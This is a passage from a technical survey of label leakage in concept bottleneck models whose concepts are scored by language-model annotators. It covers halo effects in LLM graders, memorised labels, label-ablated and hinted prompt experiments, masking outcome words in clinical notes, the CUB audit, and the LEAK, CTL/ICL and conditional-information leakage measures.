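| Different essays and rubrics | Mean 0.264, range 0.15–0.49 (ENEM) | 0.00–0.07 (ASAP set 7); 0.26 (ASAP set 8) |
| Same essays and rubric, ASAP set 7 | Median 0.19, range 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
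| Same essays and rubric, ASAP set 8 | Median 0.37, range 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, the models' mean exceeded the pooled human value of 0.148 by slightly more than the preset margin of 0.10. But the models had graded Portuguese essays on one rubric, while the human raters had graded English essays on another. Sunkavalli then had the models grade the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores together. This reversed the result, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set of essays.

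Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second check was a response to criticism of the first and was done after the first result was known. Another reason for caution is that the same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00–0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and 0.36–0.59 when the analysis included the models. This is probably because two raters analysed alone largely determine the estimated quality of each essay. When 11 language models are added, the estimate mostly reflects the models' scores, so a human who rates an essay higher than the models do will appear to have a halo. The second comparison may therefore be biased against the human raters.

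A low residual halo wouldn't rule out leakage, because residual halo measures only what is peculiar to each rater. If every model forms the same favourable impression of an essay, the analysis counts that impression as the essay's quality and removes it. Different annotators would be expected to share an impression if they all inferred the label from the same text.

### Tests that manipulate the impression

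An experiment can separate halo from true quality by changing only the impression. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20 models that were current at the time. In a management decision scenario, each model rated one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale. A second version of the prompt added another, supposedly independent attribute, either good or bad. The halo score is positive when the rating moves in the direction of the added information. In the usual form of the measure, a change from 4 to 6 gives a score of 0.33.

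All 20 models had positive average scores, from 0.14 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The average in the paper's table is 0.34, while a random baseline scored −0.02. This closely resembles the case of the missing decor, since the models had to rate an attribute with little or no direct evidence in the prompt. The same objection applies, that some of the shift could be sensible inference, because a product with one excellent feature may well be better than average in other respects and the scale had no "not stated" option.

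In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead altered the texts, using 18 types of change that each targeted a particular aspect of quality. They found that language models confused the criteria. This confusion is harder to explain as sensible inference, because the changes were targeted and the models had the whole text.

A later test gave weaker and less consistent results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models invented legal cases that differed only in someone's prestige, with 10 valid runs per version where possible. The models awarded roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much compensation when the defendant was a prestigious company, versus 3 times in the human benchmark. A prestigious job led to clearly longer sentences in only one of the four models that gave usable answers. An expert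 witness's university changed the rated likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, versus 1.5 points in people. The study is small and measures awards and sentences instead of attribute ratings, so it replicates Malberg and colleagues' finding only loosely. The higher awards may also reflect an association between a company's prestige and its ability to pay.

### Evidence against a strong halo

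*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail, with a separate call for each attribute. Among the 19 models left after excluding two whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, pairs of models agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same response overall and on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. If a model's attribute answers simply followed its overall verdict, two models with opposite verdicts would disagree about almost every attribute that counts in a response's favour.

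The small drop suggests that most attribute judgments don't depend on the overall preference. In one case, the 19 models split 8 to 11 over which response gave better advice on home workouts, but all 19 rated the same response as more specific.

Agreement was much lower for some of the attributes that mattered most to the verdict. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would genuine disagreement about the facts, because a model that judges a response more accurate has good reason to prefer it. Cao and colleagues also counted an attribute comparison only if both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. This rule probably excludes many doubtful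 cases, where an overall impression could most influence the answer.

### From graders to annotators

Grading differs from bottleneck annotation because a grader judges how good something is, often by overlapping criteria, whereas an annotator may only have to report whether a review mentions parking. The halo studies also measure how attribute scores relate to each other or to an added cue. None of them tests whether the scores predict a separate task label better than the true attributes would, so their figures are not estimates of leakage in a bottleneck.

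The situations in which halo appears are more likely to carry over than its size. One such situation is when a model is asked for several scores at once. Sunkavalli found that scoring one competency per call roughly halved the residual halo, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call by default to avoid such effects. Feng and colleagues' pipeline and REC-CBM's request several concepts in one response, so they are more exposed than pipelines that ask about one at a time. Evaluative concepts such as "service quality" are probably also at greater risk than concrete ones such as "mentions a waiter", because a general impression offers more guidance about evaluative concepts.

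Work on annotation for social science is closer to the bottleneck setting. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted language models' annotations by 12–13 points and changes in context shifted them by 69–85 points. Such errors can weaken, exaggerate or reverse the relationships that a researcher later estimates from the annotations.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates the statistical condition with a language model that searches patient records for harmful side effects. If the model makes more errors for patients on a new drug than for those on the standard one, the estimated effect of the drug will be biased. In a bottleneck, the annotations are the regression's inputs instead of its outcome, but errors that depend on the label distort the regression weights in a similar way.

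### Labels remembered from pretraining

A language model may recall the label from pretraining instead of inferring it from the text. Many bottleneck experiments use public datasets of reviews, and the model's pretraining data may include the same reviews with their ratings. The model may also recognise the case that a text describes. For example, its training data may cover Enron's bankruptcy in 2001, which could influence its answer about whether Enron's annual report for 2000 is open about the company's debts. In the fallback formula, this memory pushes P(y | x) close to 0 or 1, even when the text's wording gives no clue to the label.

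A bottleneck that relies on an annotator's memory of labels will look more accurate on an old public test set than it is on new texts, because the annotator has no labels to remember for new texts. Inferring the label from a review's tone, by contrast, also works on new reviews.

To check the essay collections for memorisation, Sunkavalli gave 11 of the models the first 150 words of real essays and measured how closely their continuations matched the originals. Synthetic essays, generated after the models' training, served as controls. A model failed if its overlap on the real essays was more than three standard deviations above the controls, and none failed in any of the 22 combinations of model and collection. Sunkavalli describes this method as a weak detector, and it tests only for memory of the text. A model that fails to reproduce a review word for word could still remember that it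 was favourable.

Malberg and colleagues tested how knowing the outcome affects a model's judgment, though they supplied the outcome in the prompt instead of relying on the model's memory. In their test of hindsight bias, models assessed an estimate that other people had made. One version of the prompt also included the true value, which those people could not have known. Including it shifted the assessments toward hindsight for all 20 models, with average scores between 0.12 and 0.53. An annotator that knows how a case ended may therefore judge the earlier evidence differently, even if the question concerns only what people knew at the time.

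## What changes when the prompt hides the task?

An annotator can pick up the task label from the wording of its prompt or infer it from the text. To measure how much the wording contributes, a researcher can have the same model answer the same concept questions about the same texts, once with a prompt that states the task and once with a label-ablated prompt, which leaves out the task, the class names and any other hint of the label.

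Researchers who manage human annotators already take a similar precaution. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends training annotators without mentioning the theory their work will test or the results the researchers expect. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test on a text bottleneck, so its design has to draw on experiments with other systems.

### A ladder of prompts

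The full experiment uses four prompts. For restaurant reviews, each would contain the same concept question, the same permitted answers and one extra sentence.

| Prompt | Extra sentence |
|---|---|
| Task and class names | "Your answer will help classify this review as positive or negative." |
| Task only | "Your answer will help classify this review by sentiment." |
| Label-ablated | "Your answer will help describe what this review contains." |
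| Hinted | "This review is positive" or "This review is negative", true for a random half of the reviews and false for the rest |

Anyone who knows the task is sentiment can guess the classes, so the top two prompts will probably give similar results here. The results would differ more for a task such as predicting the outcome of a hospital stay, where the classes could be about death, readmission or length of stay.

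Because the hint is right only half the time, it is unrelated to the review's real label and to the true value of the concept. If answers tend to follow the hint, the hint must be the cause. For example, if the annotator finds praise for the service in 58% of the reviews with a "positive" hint and 44% of those with a "negative" one, the hint accounts for about 14 percentage points. Running every review with both hints would give a more precise estimate, because it compares each review with itself.

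The label-ablated prompt has a neutral extra sentence because any change in wording can change the answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports an experiment in which a language model repeatedly chose between two business models. Restructuring the prompt's clauses without changing the meaning shifted the choices by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Changing the model's role from investor to environmental activist had an even larger effect. A role should therefore stay the same in all four prompts unless it names the task.

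Very short prompts can also make a model favour the permitted answer words less strongly. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares this effect across prompts. For sentiment, a base version of Llama 3.1 gave the word "negative" a value of 0.006 and "positive" a value of 0.019 with a minimal prompt, compared with 0.23 and 0.30 with full instructions. An ablation that also deletes the concept's definition or the answer options would mix this effect with the effect of hiding the task.

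Removing the task's name from some prompts would not hide the task. The *REC-CBM* prompt names the grading task, but it also includes the full concept list, the rubrics and a reference answer, which would make the task obvious anyway. Asking about one concept per call would hide more, though the annotator may need the reference answer to judge some concepts.

### Removing the outcome from the text

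Hiding the task achieves little if the text states the outcome. A review may contain the words "five stars", and a hospital discharge summary usually lists the diagnosis. The experiment should therefore include a second set of texts without such statements.

Researchers have tried several ways to remove text that reveals the label from clinical notes. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes cutting each note off at the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis" or "Discharge Instructions". *VeriDx* (2026) uses a separate language model call to check whether the patient description states the confirmed diagnosis and return the phrase to remove. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the filter masks "tomorrow" only near expressions such as "discharge" or "go home", because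 elsewhere it doesn't indicate when the patient will leave.

These methods catch only explicit statements. According to *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from emergency-department records, 43% of the diagnoses that the notes support appear in them word for word, and a reader has to infer the rest.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, trained a simple text classifier to choose among 50 categories of diagnosis from the history section of discharge summaries. It was right 55.9% of the time with the original text and 55.8% after they deleted the diagnosis words. The text still contained words such as "melena", the term for black stools, which points to bleeding in the gut. On shorter summaries of the cases, replacing the diagnosis words with a placeholder raised accuracy from 49.1% with the original words to 52.5%, because the placeholder was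 itself a clue.

A model may also guess what a mask covers. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) give the example of masking "tomorrow" in the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". They masked such words in the notes used to train a classifier that predicts next-day discharge after spine surgery. The classifier's probabilities became better calibrated, but it did not consistently get better or worse at distinguishing patients who were discharged the next day from those who were not.

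Deletion can also remove evidence about the concept. "Five stars for the service" reveals the rating and also answers a question about service. To detect this, human annotators can answer the concept questions again using the edited texts. If their answers change too, the edit removed legitimate evidence. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a control model to address the same problem. It masks names in claims to stop a language model from remembering whether they were true, then repeats the masking with GPT-2-XL, which was trained before the outcomes occurred. Any change in GPT-2-XL's verdicts must come from lost information.

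### What to measure

For each concept, a researcher should compare the prompts on three quantities.

- **Label prediction.** This is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label from that one score, measured on held-out texts. It is also worth refitting the whole bottleneck for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing raw probabilities from classifiers with different calibration. In one of their tests, the probabilities showed no difference between two kinds of text even though accuracy differed by 13.4 percentage points.
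- **Agreement with human values.** The human annotators should not know the label either, or their answers may contain the same leak.
- **Movement towards the label.** This is the share of changed answers that move towards the answer more typical of the text's label. If two prompts differ only by chance, the share should be about half.

A high share of movement towards the label may reflect better accuracy rather than leakage. Naming the task can make the annotator more accurate, which also moves its answers towards the label because the true concept correlates with the label. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can look at texts where the human answer conflicts with the label, such as a positive review that complains about the service. Moving towards the label makes the answers on those texts less accurate, so better accuracy would not explain the movement.

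The researcher also needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the results vary when nothing changes. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a model's probability for the same option ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 runs of one unchanged prompt. The range persisted at temperature 0, which should make a model's output repeatable. Running the label-ablated prompt several times would show how much each of the three quantities varies when the wording stays the same.

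Since every prompt covers the same texts, the statistical tests should be paired. For yes-or-no answers, McNemar's test uses only the texts where the result changed, and tests whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. For other measures, a paired bootstrap repeatedly resamples the texts with replacement and recalculates the difference between prompts. Zhu and colleagues used this method with patients as the unit. They also corrected for running several tests at once, which matters for a bottleneck with dozens of concepts.

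### An invented example

Suppose half of 200 reviews are positive. Human annotators record whether each writer describes the service as good. Their answer fits the label in 140 reviews and conflicts with it in 60. A language model answers the same question twice for each review, once with the task hidden and once with the task and class names in the prompt.

| Human answer | Reviews | Model matches human, task hidden | Model matches human, task named | Model matches label, task hidden | Model matches label, task named |
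|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 140 | 119 | 129 | 119 | 129 |
| Conflicts with the label | 60 | 51 | 36 | 9 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 170 | 165 | 128 | 153 |

Suppose also that the two prompts give different answers for 33 reviews. Naming the task moves 29 of those answers towards the label and 4 away from it (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.00001). It also changes 19 of them from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.49).

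Hiding the task reduces label prediction from 76.5% to 64%, while agreement with humans stays about the same, at 82.5% with the task named and 85% with it hidden. If ten reruns of the prompt that hides the task matched the label on 124 to 131 reviews, the 153 matches with the task named would be far outside the variation between reruns.

Overall agreement barely changes because two opposite effects nearly cancel. Naming the task reduces agreement from 85% to 60% on the conflicting reviews and raises it from 85% to 92% on the others, where following the label happens to give the right answer. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* reports a similar cancellation. Masking names reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points because its results on true and false claims moved in opposite directions. Its accuracy after masking was 67.8%, about what it would have scored by calling every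 claim false.

### How to read the results

If hiding the task in the prompt lowers label prediction but not agreement with humans, as in the example, the original prompt was leaking the task label into the scores. The simplest remedy is to keep the prompt that hides the task.

If agreement and label prediction both fall when the task is hidden, the task description may have been clarifying the concept. In a hospital note, a concept called "support" could mean help from relatives or help with breathing. An annotator whose prompt mentions readmission prediction might correctly choose the first meaning. To test this, the researcher can add the intended meaning to the concept's definition, keep the task hidden, and rerun the experiment. If agreement recovers but label prediction stays low, the task description was both clarifying the concept and leaking the label. If both recover, it was probably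 only clarifying the concept.

Agreement can also fall while label prediction stays the same. Hiding the task may then have made leakage worse, because a vaguer question can lead the annotator to rely more on its general impression of the text, so its scores carry less information about the concept and more about the label.

If the concept scores stay the same when the prompt hides the task, leakage is still possible. The annotator may infer the label from the text under every prompt, or the concept questions may reveal the task, as Ludan and colleagues' fake-news concepts could.

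Some benchmarks for medical AI use a language model to simulate the results of tests that a patient never had. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran such simulators with the patient's history and diagnosis, with the history alone, and with only the patient's sex and main complaint. They then used a classifier trained on real laboratory results to recover the diagnosis from the simulated ones. Adding the diagnosis to the history raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, probably because the history already revealed so much about the diagnosis.

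Their data also show why conflicting cases need a separate check. They looked at real results that were unusual for the diagnosis, such as a normal value where most patients have an abnormal one. One simulator replaced 39% of these with the typical result when it had only the patient's sex and complaint, and 61% when it had the history and diagnosis. The extra information raised the classifier's average probability for the correct diagnosis by only 0.028.

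Small effects from masking are similarly ambiguous. *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025) describes a medical audio model that learns from reports written by a language model. When the researchers masked diagnosis and outcome words in the reports and retrained the model, its area under the ROC curve fell by an average of 0.0047 on the tasks most likely to benefit from leakage. They conclude that leakage contributed little. But the masked reports kept the symptoms and other findings, which may have been enough to imply the diagnosis.

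If naming the task has no effect but the hinted prompt changes the answers, information about the label can influence the annotator, which may already be inferring the label under every prompt. If the hint has no effect either, the concept is more likely to be safe from leakage. Even so, the annotator might ignore a hint that contradicts the review and still use the label it infers from the text.

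### The endorsement experiment

The closest published experiment to the hinted prompt is in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. The researchers asked a model which of two business models was more likely to succeed and added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed "this model". They ran each version 20 times. Compared with the unknown person's endorsement, Thiel's shifted the annotations by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2. The researchers interpret this as a halo effect because the business descriptions stayed the same.

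The interpretation is debatable. A famous investor's backing may well improve a company's chances, so a model asked about success has some reason to consider it. The same shift would be harder to defend if the model had been asked whether the business plan was clearly written. The experiment also had no version without an endorsement, so it measures the difference between famous and unknown backers rather than the effect of adding an endorsement.

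The shift is about half the 24-point range across runs of an unchanged prompt. Averaging 20 runs made it detectable, but every run used the same two business models. More runs would make the estimate for that pair more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the effect occurs for other pairs. Testing a bottleneck therefore requires many texts as well as repeated runs.

### What a rubric reveals without the response

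The wording of a question can also make its answer predictable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether responses to health questions met criteria that clinicians had written for each conversation. They then trained a classifier to predict these pass-or-fail verdicts from the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, and some of its performance measures exceeded 0.8 even after they adjusted for unequal numbers of passes and fails. They found a similar pattern with criteria for research questions.

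Another possible explanation besides bias is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most responses will fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, and a classifier can learn this from the criterion's wording.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested whether the judge responded to changes in the evidence. They created 493 pairs of responses, one meant to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the response, the verdict changed for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Another language model wrote the altered responses and criteria, and its mistakes may explain some of these failures, despite manual checks. The judge was a small model. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that the wording caused the verdicts.

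Predictable wording is less of a problem in a bottleneck because every text gets the same question. If the wording alone determined the answer, every text would get the same score, which could not reveal the label. Material that varies between texts, such as a reference answer, could still reveal it.

The low reversal rates are a bigger concern for the ablation test. An annotator that barely responds to the evidence may also barely respond to the prompt, and its stable answers would look reassuring. A researcher can check for this by reversing the evidence in some texts, such as by changing "the waiter was rude" to "the waiter was kind", and seeing whether the answers change.

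### A medical bottleneck that needs the test

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for which label ablation would be especially useful. The system identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, from clinical measurements and eight yes-or-no concepts that Llama 3 scores from hospital notes. Adding these concepts raised accuracy from 69% to 79%.

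The pneumonia prompt that Narain and colleagues published does not mention ARDS, so its wording is unlikely to leak the label. The discharge summaries are a greater risk. The researchers chose them partly because they include final diagnoses, and one of the eight concepts is an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS.

They argue that concepts from notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labeling. But the clinician who assigned the labels also read the patients' notes, so a diagnosis in a note could affect both the label and the concept scores. They report Parisini and colleagues' leakage measure for the concepts based on clinical measurements, but not for the eight that Llama 3 scored.

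Experts checked three of those eight. Llama 3 found 97% of the pneumonia cases, but only 56% of the patients it marked as having pneumonia actually had it. These false positives may have nothing to do with the label, because the model read each summary in chunks and a single "yes" marked the concept as present. But if patients without pneumonia were more likely to be marked as having it when they had ARDS, the pneumonia score would be leaking the label. Narain and colleagues do not break the errors down by label or repeat the annotation with mentions of ARDS removed from the summaries.

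## How accurately would correct concept values predict the label?

An annotator can still infer the label from the text even if the prompt doesn't reveal the task. To detect leakage from either the prompt or the text, a researcher can train a classifier on concept values obtained independently, usually from humans, and measure how well it predicts the label. This classifier is the concept-only baseline.

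The comparison requires texts for which people have answered the same concept questions as the annotator. The researcher fits one classifier to the human values and another of the same kind to the annotator's scores, then tests both on the same held-out texts. Suppose human answers about food, service and decor predict a review's rating with 70% accuracy, and the annotator's answers to the same questions predict it with 80%. The extra 10 points are a sign of leakage, but they could have other causes.

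This comparison is a practical version of the marginal definition of leakage, applied to all the concepts together, so an annotator's random mistakes can hide leakage here too. A linear classifier may also understate how well the true values can predict the label, for example if ratings drop sharply only when the food and the service are both bad. Repeating the comparison with a more flexible classifier would show whether the surplus depends on using a linear one.

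### The CUB audit

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The photographs cover 200 species, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

CUB has two sets of concept labels. In the original set, one crowd worker per photograph recorded which of 312 attributes were present and how certain the worker was about each. For the second set, Koh and colleagues reduced the list to 112 attributes and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. Bottleneck research usually uses these class-level labels.

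Saralajew and colleagues gave three kinds of classifier the values that people had assigned to the 112 concepts for each image. The best, a small neural network, identified the species in 37.5% of test photographs. A standard jointly trained bottleneck identified it in 72.6%. A concept embedding model, which gives its final classifier a vector for each concept instead of a single score, reached 76.9%.

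Both of those models learned from class-level labels, so they are not quite comparable with a per-image baseline. Retraining the standard bottleneck on per-image labels lowered its accuracy to 58.2%, still about 20 points above the baseline.

The class-level labels agree with the per-image labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% when the comparison includes only answers that workers were certain about. The two can differ because an attribute is hidden in a particular photograph, because the majority vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females, or because a crowd worker made a mistake.

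A model can still match the class-level labels perfectly without examining any attribute. Each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so a model that recognises the species can infer them all. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would match about 82% of the class-level labels, whereas the standard bottleneck matched 94.8%. On this dataset, very high concept accuracy therefore suggests that the model recognises species. Class-level labels are also useless for a concept-only baseline, because they would identify every species and no bottleneck could do better.

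To find out how species information gets into the scores, the researchers trained models that differed in how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, and all the models in the table learned from class-level labels.

| Area available to each score | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
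|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting each score to a 33-pixel patch reduced species accuracy from 72% to 43%. The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the original scores came from outside the patch. They caution that changing the network may have affected more than its field of view, and very small patches also leave out shapes and patterns needed to judge a concept. Joint training raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%, as one would expect if the species label influenced the scores.

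Scores can be unfaithful even when their accuracy, here 43%, is close to the baseline of 37.5%. With class-level training, scores for head concepts were strongest near the head in the photograph 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts were strongest near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head to score wings, bodies and tails, because heads are good for telling species apart. With per-image training, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, and the scores predicted the species only 25% of the time.

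The concept embedding model did worse on a related test. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had nearly the same effect. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a person reading the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

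### Why 37% is a reference band

Saralajew and colleagues call 37% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, partly because crowd workers' mistakes make the human values worse predictors than the true values would be. Yes-or-no labels also don't record degree, such as how curved a beak is. A bottleneck might therefore legitimately exceed 37%, and the researchers treat a large surplus as a reason to investigate further.

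Their results give a rough idea of how much degree could matter. For the standard bottleneck trained on per-image labels, a linear classifier predicted the species with 57.2% accuracy from the soft scores and 52.1% from the same scores rounded to yes or no. Numerical detail therefore accounts for about 5 of the 20 points above the baseline, and some of that detail may be leakage. The other 15 points must have another cause, such as leakage that survives rounding or errors in the human labels.

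### The LEAK score

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns the baseline into a single number. The method first ranks the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the scores of the first ℓ concepts and another on their true values. It compares them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

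gap_ℓ = F1(first ℓ scores) − F1(first ℓ true values)

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on true values, which keeps LEAK between 0 and 1. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to see, since their true values should predict the label poorly.

The study applied LEAK to image bottlenecks whose concept labels came from people, known ground truth or vision-language models. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3d (a set of synthetic scenes), predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA, and identify the bird species in CUB.

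| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or ground-truth labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, answering yes or no | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity scores, used directly | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity scores, imitated by a trained model | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

LLaVA-Phi3 is the closest of these to a language-model annotator for text. Its prompt stated the image's class and then asked whether a concept was present. A network learned from those answers and scored new images without being told their class. On CelebA, the resulting bottleneck predicted gender as well as the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 0.95, but had a LEAK score of 0.99. The study did not test a prompt without the class name, so its results don't show how much of the leakage came from the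 prompt.

The near-zero LEAK values on CUB are weak evidence that the concept scores didn't leak the species, which the prompt named there too. If the 112 concepts had class-level labels, as is usual, their true values would identify the species. The concept scores could then rarely predict it better, so LEAK would be low even if they leaked it. LEAK also stays low when the concept scores predict the label poorly. For example, the bottleneck that used CLIP scores directly had a LEAK of 0.01 on CUB, but its F1 for the species was only 0.27.

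LEAK also depends on what a classifier predicts when the concepts carry no information about the label. In the invented example of five concepts unrelated to the label, LEAK would be about 0.52 if the classifier trained on true values guessed at random. If it labeled every review positive instead, its F1 for the positive class would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and LEAK would fall to about 0.28, even though the concept scores would be the same. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, would avoid this problem.

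### Measures based on information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept instead of training classifiers. With S_i as the score for concept i, C_i as its true value and H as entropy, meaning uncertainty in bits, their concepts-task leakage is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(S_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y)).

Interconcept leakage compares how strongly two scores are related with how strongly their true values are related:

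ICL_ij = max(0, I(S_i;S_j) / √(H(S_i)H(S_j)) − I(C_i;C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j))).

Averaging over concepts gives one CTL and one ICL score for the whole bottleneck. In the example of five unrelated concepts, CTL is about 0.12 and ICL is about 0.02. ICL is above zero because the scores all copy the label on some texts, which makes them agree with each other slightly more than the true concepts do.

To test these measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the harm done by interventions. They calculated this harm as the accuracy of a classifier trained on true concept values (the concept-only baseline) minus the accuracy of the bottleneck's own classifier when given true values. A large difference means the bottleneck's classifier has learned to rely on something other than the concepts. Across six synthetic settings, the correlation between CTL and this difference ranged from 0.54 to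 0.84. Narain and colleagues later applied the measure to part of their ARDS system.

Parisini and colleagues estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points, which suits continuous scores. When the answers for a text are categorical, a researcher can instead count how often each combination of answer and label occurs. Each negative difference becomes zero before averaging, so in small samples chance variation pushes the average above zero even when nothing leaks.

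Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the conditional form of leakage as

I(S;Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | S, C),

where S and C now contain all the concepts. One classifier predicts the label from the true concept values, and another predicts it from the true values and the scores together. The average log loss of each, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, estimates one of the two entropies. If adding the scores lowers the loss, they contain information about the label that the true concepts lack.

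The estimate is a difference between two imperfect losses, so it is sensitive to the choice of classifier. Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, followed the true level most reliably. A neural network with one hidden layer worked reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests gave estimates that hardly changed with the level of leakage and were often negative, which a true amount of information cannot be.

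Overfitting is a likely cause of negative estimates, since the classifier with more inputs can do worse on held-out data. The estimate can also be positive without any leakage if the classifier given only the true values misses a pattern that the scores make easier to learn. Makonnen and colleagues also adjusted the classifiers' confidence before measuring the loss, because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With only a few hundred annotated reviews, it would be sensible to report the estimate from more than one classifier.

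### Using the annotator's own guess of the label

All of these measures compare the scores with the gold label. With a language model, a researcher can also ask the annotator what it thinks the label is, in a separate call that includes no concept questions. The test is then a regression for each concept,

S = α + βC + γG + error,

where C is the human value and G is the model's guess. If the annotator relies only on evidence about the concept, γ should be close to zero. A positive γ means that, among texts with the same human value, the annotator gives higher scores when it believes the review is positive.

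The guess is a better choice than the gold label because an annotator that hasn't seen or remembered the label can only be influenced by its belief about the label. Suppose an annotator reports the true concept on 70% of texts and copies its guess on the other 30%, and the concept is unrelated to the label. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, γ, the coefficient on the guess, is 0.3. If the guess is right 80% of the time and the researcher uses the gold label instead, the coefficient falls to 0.18. For a harder task, such as predicting hospital readmission, the guess might be right only 60% of the time, and the coefficient would be 0.06.

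The model's wrong guesses are also useful because, if the regression includes both the guess and the gold label, γ depends on the texts where the two differ. If the guess influences the model's concept scores, the scores will shift toward the guess even when it is wrong.

Adding the gold label to the regression protects against a false alarm caused by human error. Suppose the true concept matches the label 80% of the time, the human values are 90% accurate, and the annotator is always right about the concept and guesses the label correctly 90% of the time. Regressing the annotator's concept value on the human value and the annotator's label guess gives the guess a coefficient of γ = 0.20 even though nothing leaks, because the guess helps to correct the human mistakes. Adding the gold label reduces γ to zero, but γ would still be 0.3 for an annotator that copies its guess on 30% of texts.

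The correction assumes that the model's wrong guesses are unrelated to the concept. That won't always be true, since a long complaint about the service may make the model misjudge a positive review. There may also be too few wrong guesses to learn much from. If the model is right about 95% of 1,000 reviews, only 50 reviews are informative, though using its probability for each label instead of a hard guess would help.

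The regression detects influence, which is not always leakage. A guess no better than chance can distort the scores without adding any information about the real label, so a researcher still needs the concept-only baseline to find out whether the influence raises accuracy.

### When the human values are the problem

All the comparisons treat the human values as correct. In the example with the perfect annotator, the human values would predict the label with 74% accuracy, and the annotator's scores would predict it with 80% accuracy. The conditional estimate would be about 0.105 bits, nearly twice the 0.055 bits for the earlier invented annotator that copied the label on 30% of texts. An annotator that is more accurate than the humans can therefore appear to leak more than one that does leak.

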